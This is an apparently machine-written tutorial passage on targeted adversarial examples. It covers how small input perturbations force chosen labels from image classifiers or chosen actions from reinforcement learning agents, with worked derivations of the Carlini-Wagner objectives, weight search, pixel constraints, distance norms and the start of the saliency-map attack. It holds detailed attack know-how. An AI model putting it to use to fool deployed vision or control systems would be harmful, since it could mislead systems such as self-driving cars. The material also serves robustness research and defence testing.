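# Targeted adversarial examples and their use to steer reinforcement learning agents

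## Classifiers, trained agents and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained machine learning model makes a mistake on it. In the textbook case, an attacker changes many pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and an image classifier that had labeled the photograph correctly now gives it a different label. The attack is targeted if it succeeds only when the model gives a particular label chosen beforehand. The same method works on agents, programs that have learned by trial and error to play a game or control a machine, since many of them process their surroundings with the same kind of neural network. The attacker then chooses an action instead of a label, and a series of chosen actions can make an agent do something very different from the task it learned.

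People were evading simple classifiers well before deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the idea to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to 2004 papers on evading the linear classifiers in spam filters. Attacks on deep image classifiers followed in 2013, and attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents in 2017.

### How a classifier arrives at a label

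A neural classifier is a function with a fixed list of possible answers. Its input $x$ is a list of numbers, which for a grey image means one brightness value per pixel, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A digit from MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten numerals, is 784 such numbers. The network puts them through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions and ends with one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $Z(x)$ in the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. A last step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

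$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The label $C(x)$ is the class with the largest value. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding five to every logit doesn't change them. An attacker who wants the second class must therefore make its logit larger than the first class's, by raising one, lowering the other, or both.

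Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. To reduce it, the training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss would change as each weight changed. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gradient, $\nabla_x J$, has one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss would change as that pixel got brighter. Backpropagation, which computes the weight gradient during training, can compute this one too. The attacker can then change the pixels to raise the loss for the correct label, which pushes the network towards some mistake, or to lower the loss for a chosen wrong label,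 which pushes it towards that label.

### Adversarial examples, targeted and untargeted

The model under attack is called the victim. The perturbation $\delta$ is the change added to the original input $x$, and $C^*(x)$ is the correct label. An untargeted attack succeeds if $C(x+\delta) \neq C^*(x)$. A targeted attack succeeds only if $C(x+\delta) = t$, where $t$ is a wrong label the attacker chose in advance. In both cases, $\delta$ must stay within the attack budget $\epsilon$, the largest perturbation allowed, measured in a norm, which reduces the changes in thousands of pixels to a single number.

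Every successful targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one, but an attacker who wanted a 3 to be classified as a 1 has failed if it is classified as an 8. Carlini and Wagner regard the untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate version of attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the result closest to the original. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) points out that targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent when there are only two classes. If a filter no longer classifies a message as spam, for example, it must classify it as legitimate.

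*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and showed that a change too small to see can alter how a good classifier labels an image. An optimiser searched for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen label, so these first adversarial examples for deep networks were targeted. AlexNet, whose 2012 ImageNet results had started the rush to deep learning in computer vision, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich" after classifying the originals correctly. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

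Random noise harms accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that an adversarial example made for one model often works on another, which is called transfer. They describe the share that transfers as relatively large, but their figures vary a great deal. Images made to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate on a similar network with layers of 100 units, while somewhat larger random noise caused no errors. For two networks trained on separate halves of the data, images made to fool one caused an error rate of only 5.9% on the other, compared with 2.4% for noise of about the same size. Enlarging the perturbations by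 about half raised the 5.9% to 43%. These were all small networks of a simple type, so the results show that transfer happens but are little evidence of how often to expect it elsewhere.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" in the space of images, so improbable that a test set never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near almost every test image. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simpler explanation. If a model only computes a weighted sum, $w^\top x$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the result by $w^\top \delta$. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ can increase the sum most by changing every pixel by $\epsilon$, in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The total change is then $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs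 and $m$ is the average size of a weight, so it grows with the size of the image even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.1$, the 784 pixels of a digit shift the score by about 0.8. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and weights of the same size would shift the score by about 150. Random noise doesn't have this effect because it increases the sum at some pixels and decreases it at others, and these changes mostly cancel.

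On this view, depth has little to do with the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers, which they trained to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% once each pixel could change by 0.25, which is visible but leaves the digit legible. They hypothesised that deep networks are linear enough for the same argument to apply, and the ease with which they fooled such networks supports this.

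### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute any gradient directly. A black-box attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A no-box attacker, the most restricted, sees only the inputs. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024) use the term for an attacker who can see an agent's observations but not its actions.

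The term "black-box" is used more loosely than these definitions suggest, so two papers that report black-box results may have given their attackers quite different capabilities. NIST's black-box attacker can typically query the model and see its outputs, and NIST says recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries against a classifier. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), a black-box attacker has access to the victim's training environment, trains a substitute agent in it, and relies on perturbations transferring from the substitute to the victim.

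Most of the basic methods assume white-box access. NIST studies this setting because a defence should be tested against the worst case. Carlini and Wagner add that an attacker with only query access can train a substitute model, attack that, and transfer the result to the original model.

### Reinforcement learning

A classifier learns from examples labelled with the right answers. A reinforcement learning agent acts in an environment step by step and receives rewards instead of right answers. Training favours whatever behaviour leads to more reward.

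Atari games became the standard test after Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play seven of them from the screen alone. The games also illustrate most of the basic vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The state is the true condition of the environment, here the internal memory of the game emulator. The observation is what the agent sees of it, which in this work is the last four frames, converted to grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The agent needs more than one frame because a single frame cannot show which way a ball is moving. At each step the agent picks an action, such as a joystick movement, and receives a reward, the change in the game score. An episode is one game from start to finish. Papers on attacks often use "state" for both state and observation, which can be confusing because these attacks falsify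 the observation and leave the state unchanged.

The rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes is its policy, $\pi$. Training looks for a policy with a high return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $T$ is the last step of the episode and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point scored a hundred steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as a point scored immediately. The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and playing as well as possible afterwards.

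Experiments on attacks often use the same few training algorithms. DQN, which Mnih and colleagues used in their Atari work, trains a network to estimate the Q-function and then takes the action with the highest value. A3C, introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016), trains a policy network (the actor) and a second network that estimates how good the current situation is (the critic), while several copies of the agent gather experience in parallel. PPO also trains the policy directly. Its distinguishing feature, described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is a clipped objective that removes the incentive to move the new policy's action probabilities far from the old one's in a single update. TRPO, an older method, limits the size of each update in a way that takes more computation.

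### A policy as a classifier of actions

The Atari network of Mnih and colleagues has one output unit for each action the game allows, between 4 and 18 of them, and computes all the action values in one pass. Like an image classifier, it takes pixels as input and outputs a short list of scores, the largest of which determines the choice. The policy networks of A3C and PPO are even more like classifiers because, in games like these, they output a probability for each action. An attacker can therefore use the same method against these agents by replacing the target class with a target action.

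To compute a loss, the attacker needs a correct label, but an observation does not come with one. Huang and colleagues used the action that the policy itself rates highest, assuming that a well-trained policy is usually right. DQN posed another problem because the agent always takes the top-valued action, so a tiny change in the input almost never changes its choice, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore applied a softmax to the Q-values when computing the perturbation, while the agent still chose the top-valued action. This works, but Q-values are estimates of future score, not logits, so how sharply the softmax separates two actions depends on the scale of the game's rewards.

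When actions are continuous, such as the forces a robot applies at its joints, the policy outputs a set of quantities. An attacker therefore has no classes to target and has to specify a value or a direction instead.

### Where the likeness ends

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, whereas a classifier's answers have no influence on the next image it receives. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) treat this as an opportunity for the attacker, who can plan a sequence of perturbations that leads the agent into a situation no single mistake would have produced. It also makes the attack harder, because each perturbation has to fit an observation that does not exist until the agent has made its previous move, and one failure to force an action can spoil the rest of the plan. The attacker must also choose at which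 steps to interfere, and an episode of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible schedules, or about $10^{30}$ for a hundred steps.

Reinforcement learning also gives the agent no correct label for each action, only rewards. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if it causes any wrong output. The equivalent for an agent is causing any action other than the one it preferred, which may do little harm. Lin and colleagues observe that in Pong, a wrong move loses the point if the ball is about to reach the paddle, but does no harm while the ball is far away.

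This affects how to measure an attack's success. For a classifier, it is enough to count the misclassified images. For an agent, success depends on the whole episode and on the attacker's goal, which may be to make the agent lose points, reach a particular state, or closely match a chosen behaviour. Yamabe and colleagues give the example of an attacker who slows a self-driving car at a particular crossing to cause congestion there. The car need not crash, and its reward may hardly fall, so a test that recorded only reward could miss the attack.

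### Attacks at test time and attacks during training

These attacks target a model that has finished training. NIST calls them evasion attacks and distinguishes them from poisoning attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, the labels, the model's parameters or the training code. A backdoor attack combines elements of both, since the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the model the same pattern to trigger the error. A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own training data by acting, so interference during training also changes which situations it later learns from.

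At test time, the agent's policy is fixed and the attacker can change only its observations. Much of the research on agents models this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in which an adversary replaces each observation with a false one close to it while the environment continues from the true state. For example, an attacker can make the ball appear lower than it is in the frames a Pong agent receives, but the game still keeps score using the ball's true position.

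## The objective that forces a chosen class

An attacker who wants a classifier to output a particular label $t$ looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it. If size means the $L_2$ norm, the ordinary straight-line length $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta)=t \quad \text{and} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

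The last condition keeps every pixel between black and white, so the result is still an image. Szegedy and colleagues stated the problem in this form in 2013, and Carlini and Wagner started from it three years later. Their attack, usually called the C&W attack, solves it approximately. Their versions for two other norms, $L_0$ and $L_\infty$, force the label in the same way.

### A three-class example

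Suppose a classifier with two inputs and three classes has logits $A = 4x_1$, $B = 4x_2$ and $C = 4 - 4x_1 - 4x_2$. At $x = (0.7, 0.5)$ the logits are 2.8, 2.0 and −0.8, so the label is A. The softmax probabilities are about 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02.

To get the label B, the attacker has to make $x_2$ at least as large as $x_1$. The smallest change that does this lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ by the same amount until both equal 0.6. That gives $\delta = (-0.1, +0.1)$, with length 0.141.

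Class C is further away. Its logit overtakes A's when $2x_1 + x_2$, which starts at 1.9, falls below 1. Because $x_1$ counts double, the shortest perturbation changes it twice as much as $x_2$. This perturbation is $\delta = (-0.36, -0.18)$, with length 0.402. At the new point the logits of A, B and C are 1.36, 1.28 and 1.36. Both perturbations end on a tie, and a slightly larger step in the same direction produces the target class. An attacker who needs C has to move the input nearly three times as far as an untargeted attacker, who would settle for B.

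### Why the problem is hard to solve directly

Straight lines separate the classes in the example, but the boundaries in a deep network curve through a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and an attacker has to search for them.

The usual tool is gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers a quantity fastest. But the condition $C(x+\delta)=t$ is either true or false, and a small step almost never changes which. Halfway to B, at $(0.65, 0.55)$, the label is still A, so the label alone can't be used to measure the attack's progress. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) states that gradient descent cannot solve this problem directly because the constraint is not differentiable.

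Exact solutions exist for very small networks. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used Reluplex, a verification program that either proves that no adversarial example lies within a given distance of an image or produces one. Repeating this with shorter and shorter distances approaches the true minimum. But the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and at the time it was feasible only for networks with a few hundred nodes. The test network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons, yet Reluplex finished in only 38 of 90 attempts with distance measured in the $L_\infty$ norm.

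### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. They minimised

$$c\,|\delta| + \text{loss}(x+\delta,\ t) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

With cross-entropy as the loss, the second term changes smoothly with the pixels, unlike the label, so an optimiser can use its gradient. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, which estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and so can take better steps than plain gradient descent. They chose a variant that also accepts upper and lower limits on each variable, which keeps the pixel values in the valid range.

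The weight $c$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes a longer perturbation relative to a less probable target. If $c$ is too large, the perturbation is too short to change the label. If it is too small, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. The attacker therefore has to solve the problem repeatedly with different weights. The closest adversarial example should come from the largest $c$ that still works. Szegedy and colleagues instead describe a search for the minimum $c$, which would be right if $c$ multiplied the loss, as it does in Carlini and Wagner's version. They note that the method would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest region), but for neural networks it is an approximation.

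### Seven candidate objectives

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty but compared different choices of penalty term. They minimised $\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$, where $f(x') \leq 0$ exactly when $C(x') = t$. They tested seven candidates for $f$ on 1,000 random MNIST instances. For each instance, they ran 20 rounds of search over $c$, with 10,000 optimisation steps per round.

The table gives the formulas as printed and the results for a randomly chosen target class. $F_i$ is the probability of class $i$, and $Z_i$ is its logit. The function $(\cdot)^+$ sets negative values to zero, and softplus, $\log(1+e^{u})$, is a smooth version of it.

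| Objective | Formula | Success | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $-\text{loss}_{F,t}(x') + 1$ (cross-entropy) | 100% | 4.35 |
| $f_2$ | $(\max_{i \neq t} F_i - F_t)^+$ | 44% | 3.22 |
| $f_3$ | $\text{softplus}(\max_{i \neq t} F_i - F_t) - \log 2$ | 44% | 3.47 |
| $f_4$ | $(0.5 - F_t)^+$ | 55% | 4.03 |
| $f_5$ | $-\log(2F_t - 2)$ | 100% | 3.58 |
| $f_6$ | $(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t)^+$ | 100% | 3.47 |
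| $f_7$ | $\text{softplus}(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t) - \log 2$ | 100% | 3.53 |

The best objective is $f_6$, the margin loss, which is the highest rival logit minus the target's logit, floored at zero. The shorter mean distance for $f_2$ is misleading because the means cover only successful attacks, and $f_2$ failed on more than half of the instances, presumably the harder ones. Cross-entropy, which Carlini and Wagner call the worst performer, was the worst only of the four objectives that always succeeded. The three based on differences in probability did much worse. They succeeded 17% to 24% of the time against the hardest target class for each image, while the other four still never failed.

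Two of the printed formulas break the paper's own condition. Cross-entropy is high when the target is improbable, so $f_1$ as printed falls below zero when the target's probability is low, and minimising it would push the image away from $t$. Since the attack always succeeded, Carlini and Wagner presumably ran it with the opposite sign. In $f_5$, the probability $F_t$ is at most 1, so $2F_t - 2$ is never positive and has no logarithm. The obvious repair, $-\log(2F_t)$, differs from cross-entropy only by a constant and should have scored about the same as $f_1$, so it is unclear what they ran as $f_5$. $f_4$ has a milder problem, since it reaches zero only when the target's probability is at least one half. With three or more classes, a class can win with less. In the example above, B draws level with A at a probability of 0.49.

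The distances also look like squared lengths. Elsewhere in the paper, the finished $L_2$ attack has a mean distance of 1.76 on MNIST with random targets, whose square is about 3.1. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports 1.95 from rerunning the attack on a network of the same design. If the figures are squares, cross-entropy perturbations were about 12% longer than those found with the margin loss, rather than 25%.

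### The margin loss in the example

For target B, the margin at the start is $2.8 - 2.0 = 0.8$, and a perturbation changes it to $0.8 + 4\delta_1 - 4\delta_2$. The attacker minimises

$$\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + c\,(0.8 + 4\delta_1 - 4\delta_2)^+$$

As long as the margin is positive, setting the derivatives to zero gives $\delta = (-2c, +2c)$, which leaves a margin of $0.8 - 16c$. At $c = 0.025$ the input moves halfway and the label stays A. At $c = 0.05$ the margin reaches zero and the perturbation is $(-0.1, +0.1)$, which matches the exact answer. Any larger $c$ gives the same minimum, because the loss is zero once the margin reaches zero, and moving further only adds length. For target C the same calculation gives $\delta = (-4c, -2c)$, and the attack first succeeds at $c = 0.09$.

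*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) identifies this floor as the advantage of the margin loss over the cross-entropy in the L-BFGS attack, because once the target class has the highest score, the optimiser only has distance left to reduce. Cross-entropy can always be reduced further by making the target more probable. In the example, cross-entropy first reaches B at $c = 0.1$, with almost exactly the shortest perturbation, but at $c = 1$ its minimum is more than three times as far from the original as necessary.

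### Vanishing gradients and the scale of the weight

The failures of $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ come from the softmax. The gradient of the target's probability is

$$\nabla F_t = F_t \Big( \nabla Z_t - \sum_j F_j \nabla Z_j \Big)$$

and the factor $F_t$ in front makes it tiny whenever the target is very improbable, which is normal at the start of a targeted attack on a confident network. Suppose all three logits in the example were ten times as large. Every input would keep its label, but the probability of C at the starting point would drop from 0.02 to about $2 \times 10^{-16}$. To move the input by even 0.01 towards C, an attacker using $f_4$ would then need a weight of about $10^{12}$. The margin loss would need a weight of only 0.009 to go all the way.

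The huge weight needed to start the search is far too large by the end. Carlini and Wagner found that, on a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target's logit rises almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Its probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and then exponentially steeper. They measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. As the gradient grows, the same weight drives the optimiser rapidly towards the target, and distance has almost no effect on its steps. When they tried weights from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, the average for $f_4$ was $10^6$.

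Carlini and Wagner apply this argument to cross-entropy as well, but there it doesn't fit. The logarithm cancels the factor $F_t$, and the gradient of the cross-entropy for the target becomes

$$-\nabla \log F_t = \sum_{i \neq t} F_i \,(\nabla Z_i - \nabla Z_t)$$

When the original class has a probability near 1, this gradient is almost the same as the gradient of the margin, so the attack starts well. That would explain why $f_1$ succeeded every time. It still found longer perturbations. Judging by the formula, one reason may be that it lowers all the rival classes in proportion to their probabilities, including those that do not need lowering. In the example, the cross-entropy path to C also lowers B, which was already losing, and reaches C with a length of 0.413 instead of 0.402.

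The gradient of cross-entropy does vanish at the start of an *untargeted* attack, where the attacker tries to raise the loss for the correct class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show that if the network is confident enough, rounding makes the gradient exactly zero. They compared losses on 43 image classifiers trained to resist attack, using the same gradient method with a fixed budget. On average, the classifiers got 54.8% of images right when the attack used cross-entropy and 50.4% when it used the margin.

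Rony and colleagues provide evidence that the weight $c$ causes much of cross-entropy's poor performance, and that cross-entropy can work well without it. Their attack, DDN, follows the cross-entropy gradient but rescales it to a fixed length at every step, so the gradient's size no longer matters. In place of $c$, DDN sets the perturbation's length directly, cutting it by 5% whenever the current image is classified as the target and raising it by 5% whenever it isn't. In targeted attacks on MNIST, DDN reached a mean distance of 1.951 after 1,000 steps, against 1.948 for the full C&W attack, and both always succeeded.

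### Searching for the weight

In theory, the margin loss gives the same answer for every sufficiently large weight $c$. In practice, gradient descent takes finite steps on a nonconvex objective, and a large weight makes the first steps favor reducing the margin loss over keeping the perturbation small, so the search can end at a more distant adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner tested weights from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded with weights below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with longer perturbations.

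Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest $c$ that works. Their search keeps a lower and an upper limit on $c$, raising the lower limit after a failure and reducing the upper one after a success. The resulting distance was within 5% of the distance for the best possible $c$ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. *Adversarial Examples can be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2021), which follows their implementation, starts at 0.001 with an upper limit of $10^9$ and runs nine rounds of 1,000 steps.

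An attacker cannot avoid the search by reusing one good weight. Rony and colleagues found that the best weight ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$ across MNIST images, a factor of more than 65,000. When they limited the C&W attack to 100 steps and a single $c$ tuned for the dataset, its success rate with targeted attacks on MNIST fell from 100% to 87%. But the full search is slow. In their untargeted MNIST test, it took about 54,000 gradient computations and 14 minutes for a batch of 1,000 images, while DDN came within 5% of C&W's distance in 100 steps and under two seconds.

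### Keeping the pixels valid

L-BFGS can handle limits on the pixels by itself, but most other optimisers can't. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways around this.

- **Projected gradient descent** takes an ordinary step and then cuts off any pixel value below 0 or above 1. This works badly with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, such as those with momentum, because the cut changes the input behind the optimiser's back.
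- **Clipped gradient descent** leaves the variables free and cuts off the values only inside the objective, replacing $f(x+\delta)$ with $f(\min(\max(x+\delta, 0), 1))$. If a variable drifts far above 1, small changes to it have no effect, the gradient is zero, and the optimiser has no way of telling that it should come back.
- **Change of variables** describes each pixel by a new, unlimited number $w_i$:

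$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh$, lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays between 0 and 1 for any value of $w_i$. In the example, the starting point $(0.7, 0.5)$ corresponds to $w = (0.42, 0)$, and the tie with B at $(0.6, 0.6)$ corresponds to $w = (0.20, 0.20)$. A completely black or white pixel would need an infinite $w_i$, so Carlini and Wagner use a factor slightly larger than one half.

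They chose the change of variables for the finished attack, although the comparison only weakly supports that choice. With the margin loss and a random target, the mean distance was 3.47 with $\tanh$, 3.41 with projection and 4.11 with clipping, and all three always succeeded. The choice of objective matters much more, since attacks using $f_2$, $f_3$ or $f_4$ succeeded at most 74% of the time, whichever method limited the pixels.

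Putting these pieces together, the $L_2$ attack searches for the $w$ that minimises

$$\Big\| \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x \Big\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\Big)$$

Carlini and Wagner search with Adam, an optimiser that sets a separate step size for each variable from running averages of its recent gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions, but Adam was much faster. In 92% of cases, it came within 95% of its best result in the first 1,000 steps.

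### Rounding to whole pixel values

An ordinary image file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, while the optimiser works with fractions. Carlini and Wagner multiply the result by 255 and round it, which can undo a perturbation that only just succeeds. If the two inputs in the example were pixels, the point $(0.34, 0.32)$, where A and C tie, would round to 87 and 82. Then $2x_1 + x_2$ is $256/255$, slightly more than 1, so the label goes back to A. Lowering the first pixel to 86 changes the label to C.

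Earlier work had mostly ignored the rounding of pixel values to whole brightness levels. This did little harm, because a perturbation of 0.1 per pixel is about 25 levels, and rounding shifts a pixel by at most half a level. The C&W attack often makes much smaller changes, which rounding can undo, so Carlini and Wagner count a success only if the rounded image has the target label. When rounding undoes the attack, they repair the image with a greedy search that changes one pixel at a time, and this search never failed.

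### The confidence parameter

An adversarial example right at the boundary is as close as possible to the original but also fragile. To get a more secure result, Carlini and Wagner lower the floor of the margin loss from zero to $-\kappa$:

$$f(x') = \max\Big( \max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa \Big)$$

Raising the target's logit now lowers the loss only until it leads every other logit by $\kappa$. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) uses an equivalent form, in which the loss is zero only when the target leads by at least $\kappa$, and the attack searches for the smallest $c$ that achieves this. Since the softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities, a lead of $\kappa$ makes the target at least $e^\kappa$ times as probable as any other class. In the example, $\kappa = 0.8$ makes B at least 2.2 times as probable as A and doubles the perturbation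 to $(-0.2, +0.2)$.

Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to zero in their main experiments and raised it to study transfer. They trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the training data, made adversarial examples for one and tested them on the other. The transfer success rate rose linearly as $\kappa$ increased from 0 to 20, reaching close to 100%. At $\kappa = 20$, the first model assigns the target a probability nearly 500 million times that of any other digit. Many examples near the first model's decision boundary fail to transfer, presumably because the second model's boundaries are in slightly different places.

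Cross-entropy loss is poor at widening the margin between the target class's logit and the others. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) finds that the margin grows quickly at first and then levels off, because the gradient shrinks as the other classes' probabilities approach zero. Researchers working on targeted transfer have therefore turned to losses based on logits. One of these, which *S⁴ST* (2024) credits to Zhao and colleagues, maximises the target's logit.

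The effect of a given $\kappa$ depends on the scale of a network's logits. If one network's logits are exactly ten times another's, the two give the same labels, but a lead of 20 in the first corresponds to a lead of only 2 in the second. Croce and Hein point out that the margin loss in general depends on this scale, which a defender could exploit to make gradients useless. They propose dividing the margin by a difference between other logits, so that the scale cancels out. In their tests with a fixed budget, this loss was about as strong on average as the plain margin (50.5% of images still classified correctly, against 50.4%). It was also more reliable, since on individual models the plain margin was up to 21% worse and never more than 5% better.

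### How close the attack comes to the minimum

Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small step makes the result worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. To avoid this, Carlini and Wagner start from several random points near the original image, no further away than the best adversarial example found so far.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues checked the result against proven minima on their small MNIST network. Where the verification program finished, a version of the attack adapted to the $L_\infty$ norm came within 11.6% of the true minimum on average, with a mean distance of 0.042 against 0.038, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower. Gradient descent reached the known best solution after a small step towards it, but random steps did not help much, which casts some doubt on random restarts as a remedy. The network was also tiny, so these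 gaps are weak evidence about large networks.

For larger networks, attacks can only be compared with one another. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, all untargeted and limited to 2,000 passes through the network per image, and scored each against the shortest perturbation that any of them had found. On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, which sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, the best attacks scored about 99%. Three of the five implementations of the $L_2$ C&W attack scored 96%, and the other two scored 85% and 65%. The 85% implementation, from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, computes the gradients of the two logits in the margin separately, so it reaches the limit on passes in fewer steps. The 65% implementation stopped after about 200 steps.

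## Distance metrics and the attack built for each

The smallest perturbation that forces a label depends on how the attacker measures size. Besides the $L_2$ norm, most work on adversarial examples uses one of two others:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

$L_0$ is the number of inputs that change by any amount, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single input. Turning one pixel of a digit from black to white is a change of size 1 in $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 is a change of size 784 in $L_0$, 2.8 in $L_2$ and 0.1 in $L_\infty$. Some papers also use $L_1$, the sum of the absolute changes.

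In the three-class example, where the input $(0.7, 0.5)$ has the label A, the cheapest perturbations that bring each target level with its strongest rival are:

| Target | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1, such as (0, +0.2) | 0.141, (−0.1, +0.1) | 0.1, (−0.1, +0.1) |
| C | 2, both inputs must fall | 0.402, (−0.36, −0.18) | 0.3, (−0.3, −0.3) |

An attacker who wants B can change one input by 0.2 or both by 0.1. Changing one input isn't enough to get C, because lowering $x_1$ to its minimum of 0 only brings C level with B.

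Colour images make $L_0$ ambiguous because each pixel has three values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three values changes, while other work counts each value separately. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) lists the usual budgets for CIFAR-10 as 360 in $L_0$ (120 pixels times three colours), 24 in $L_1$, 0.5 in $L_2$ and 8/255 in $L_\infty$. These budgets aren't equivalent. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the $L_\infty$ budget but moves the image 1.74 in $L_2$, more than three times the $L_2$ budget.

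### Why gradient descent fails for $L_0$ and $L_\infty$

Gradient descent fails when $L_0$ replaces the $L_2$ distance in the C&W objective, because $L_0$ counts the changed coordinates and a count has no useful gradient. For example, the perturbations $(0, +0.2)$ and $(0, +0.1)$ both have an $L_0$ distance of 1. The distance drops only when the change reaches exactly zero, so the gradient provides no direction for getting there.

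$L_\infty$ does have a gradient almost everywhere, but that gradient depends only on the largest change to any pixel. Suppose an attack has changed one pixel by 0.50 and another by 0.49. The distance term reduces only the first change, while the margin loss can increase the second. After a step, the first change might be 0.49 and the second 0.50, and the next step reverses them. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent quickly got stuck oscillating this way and produced very poor results.

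### The Jacobian saliency map attack

For $L_0$, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, avoided gradient descent on the distance altogether. Their method, now known as the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), starts with the original image and adds pixels to the perturbation two at a time. On handwritten digits it works like this:

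1. Compute the derivative of every class's score with respect to every pixel. This table of derivatives is the Jacobian. Papernot and colleagues take the scores before the softmax, because the softmax makes the derivatives extreme.
2. For each pair of pixels $p$ and $q$, add up their effects on the target and on all the other classes:

$$\alpha_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

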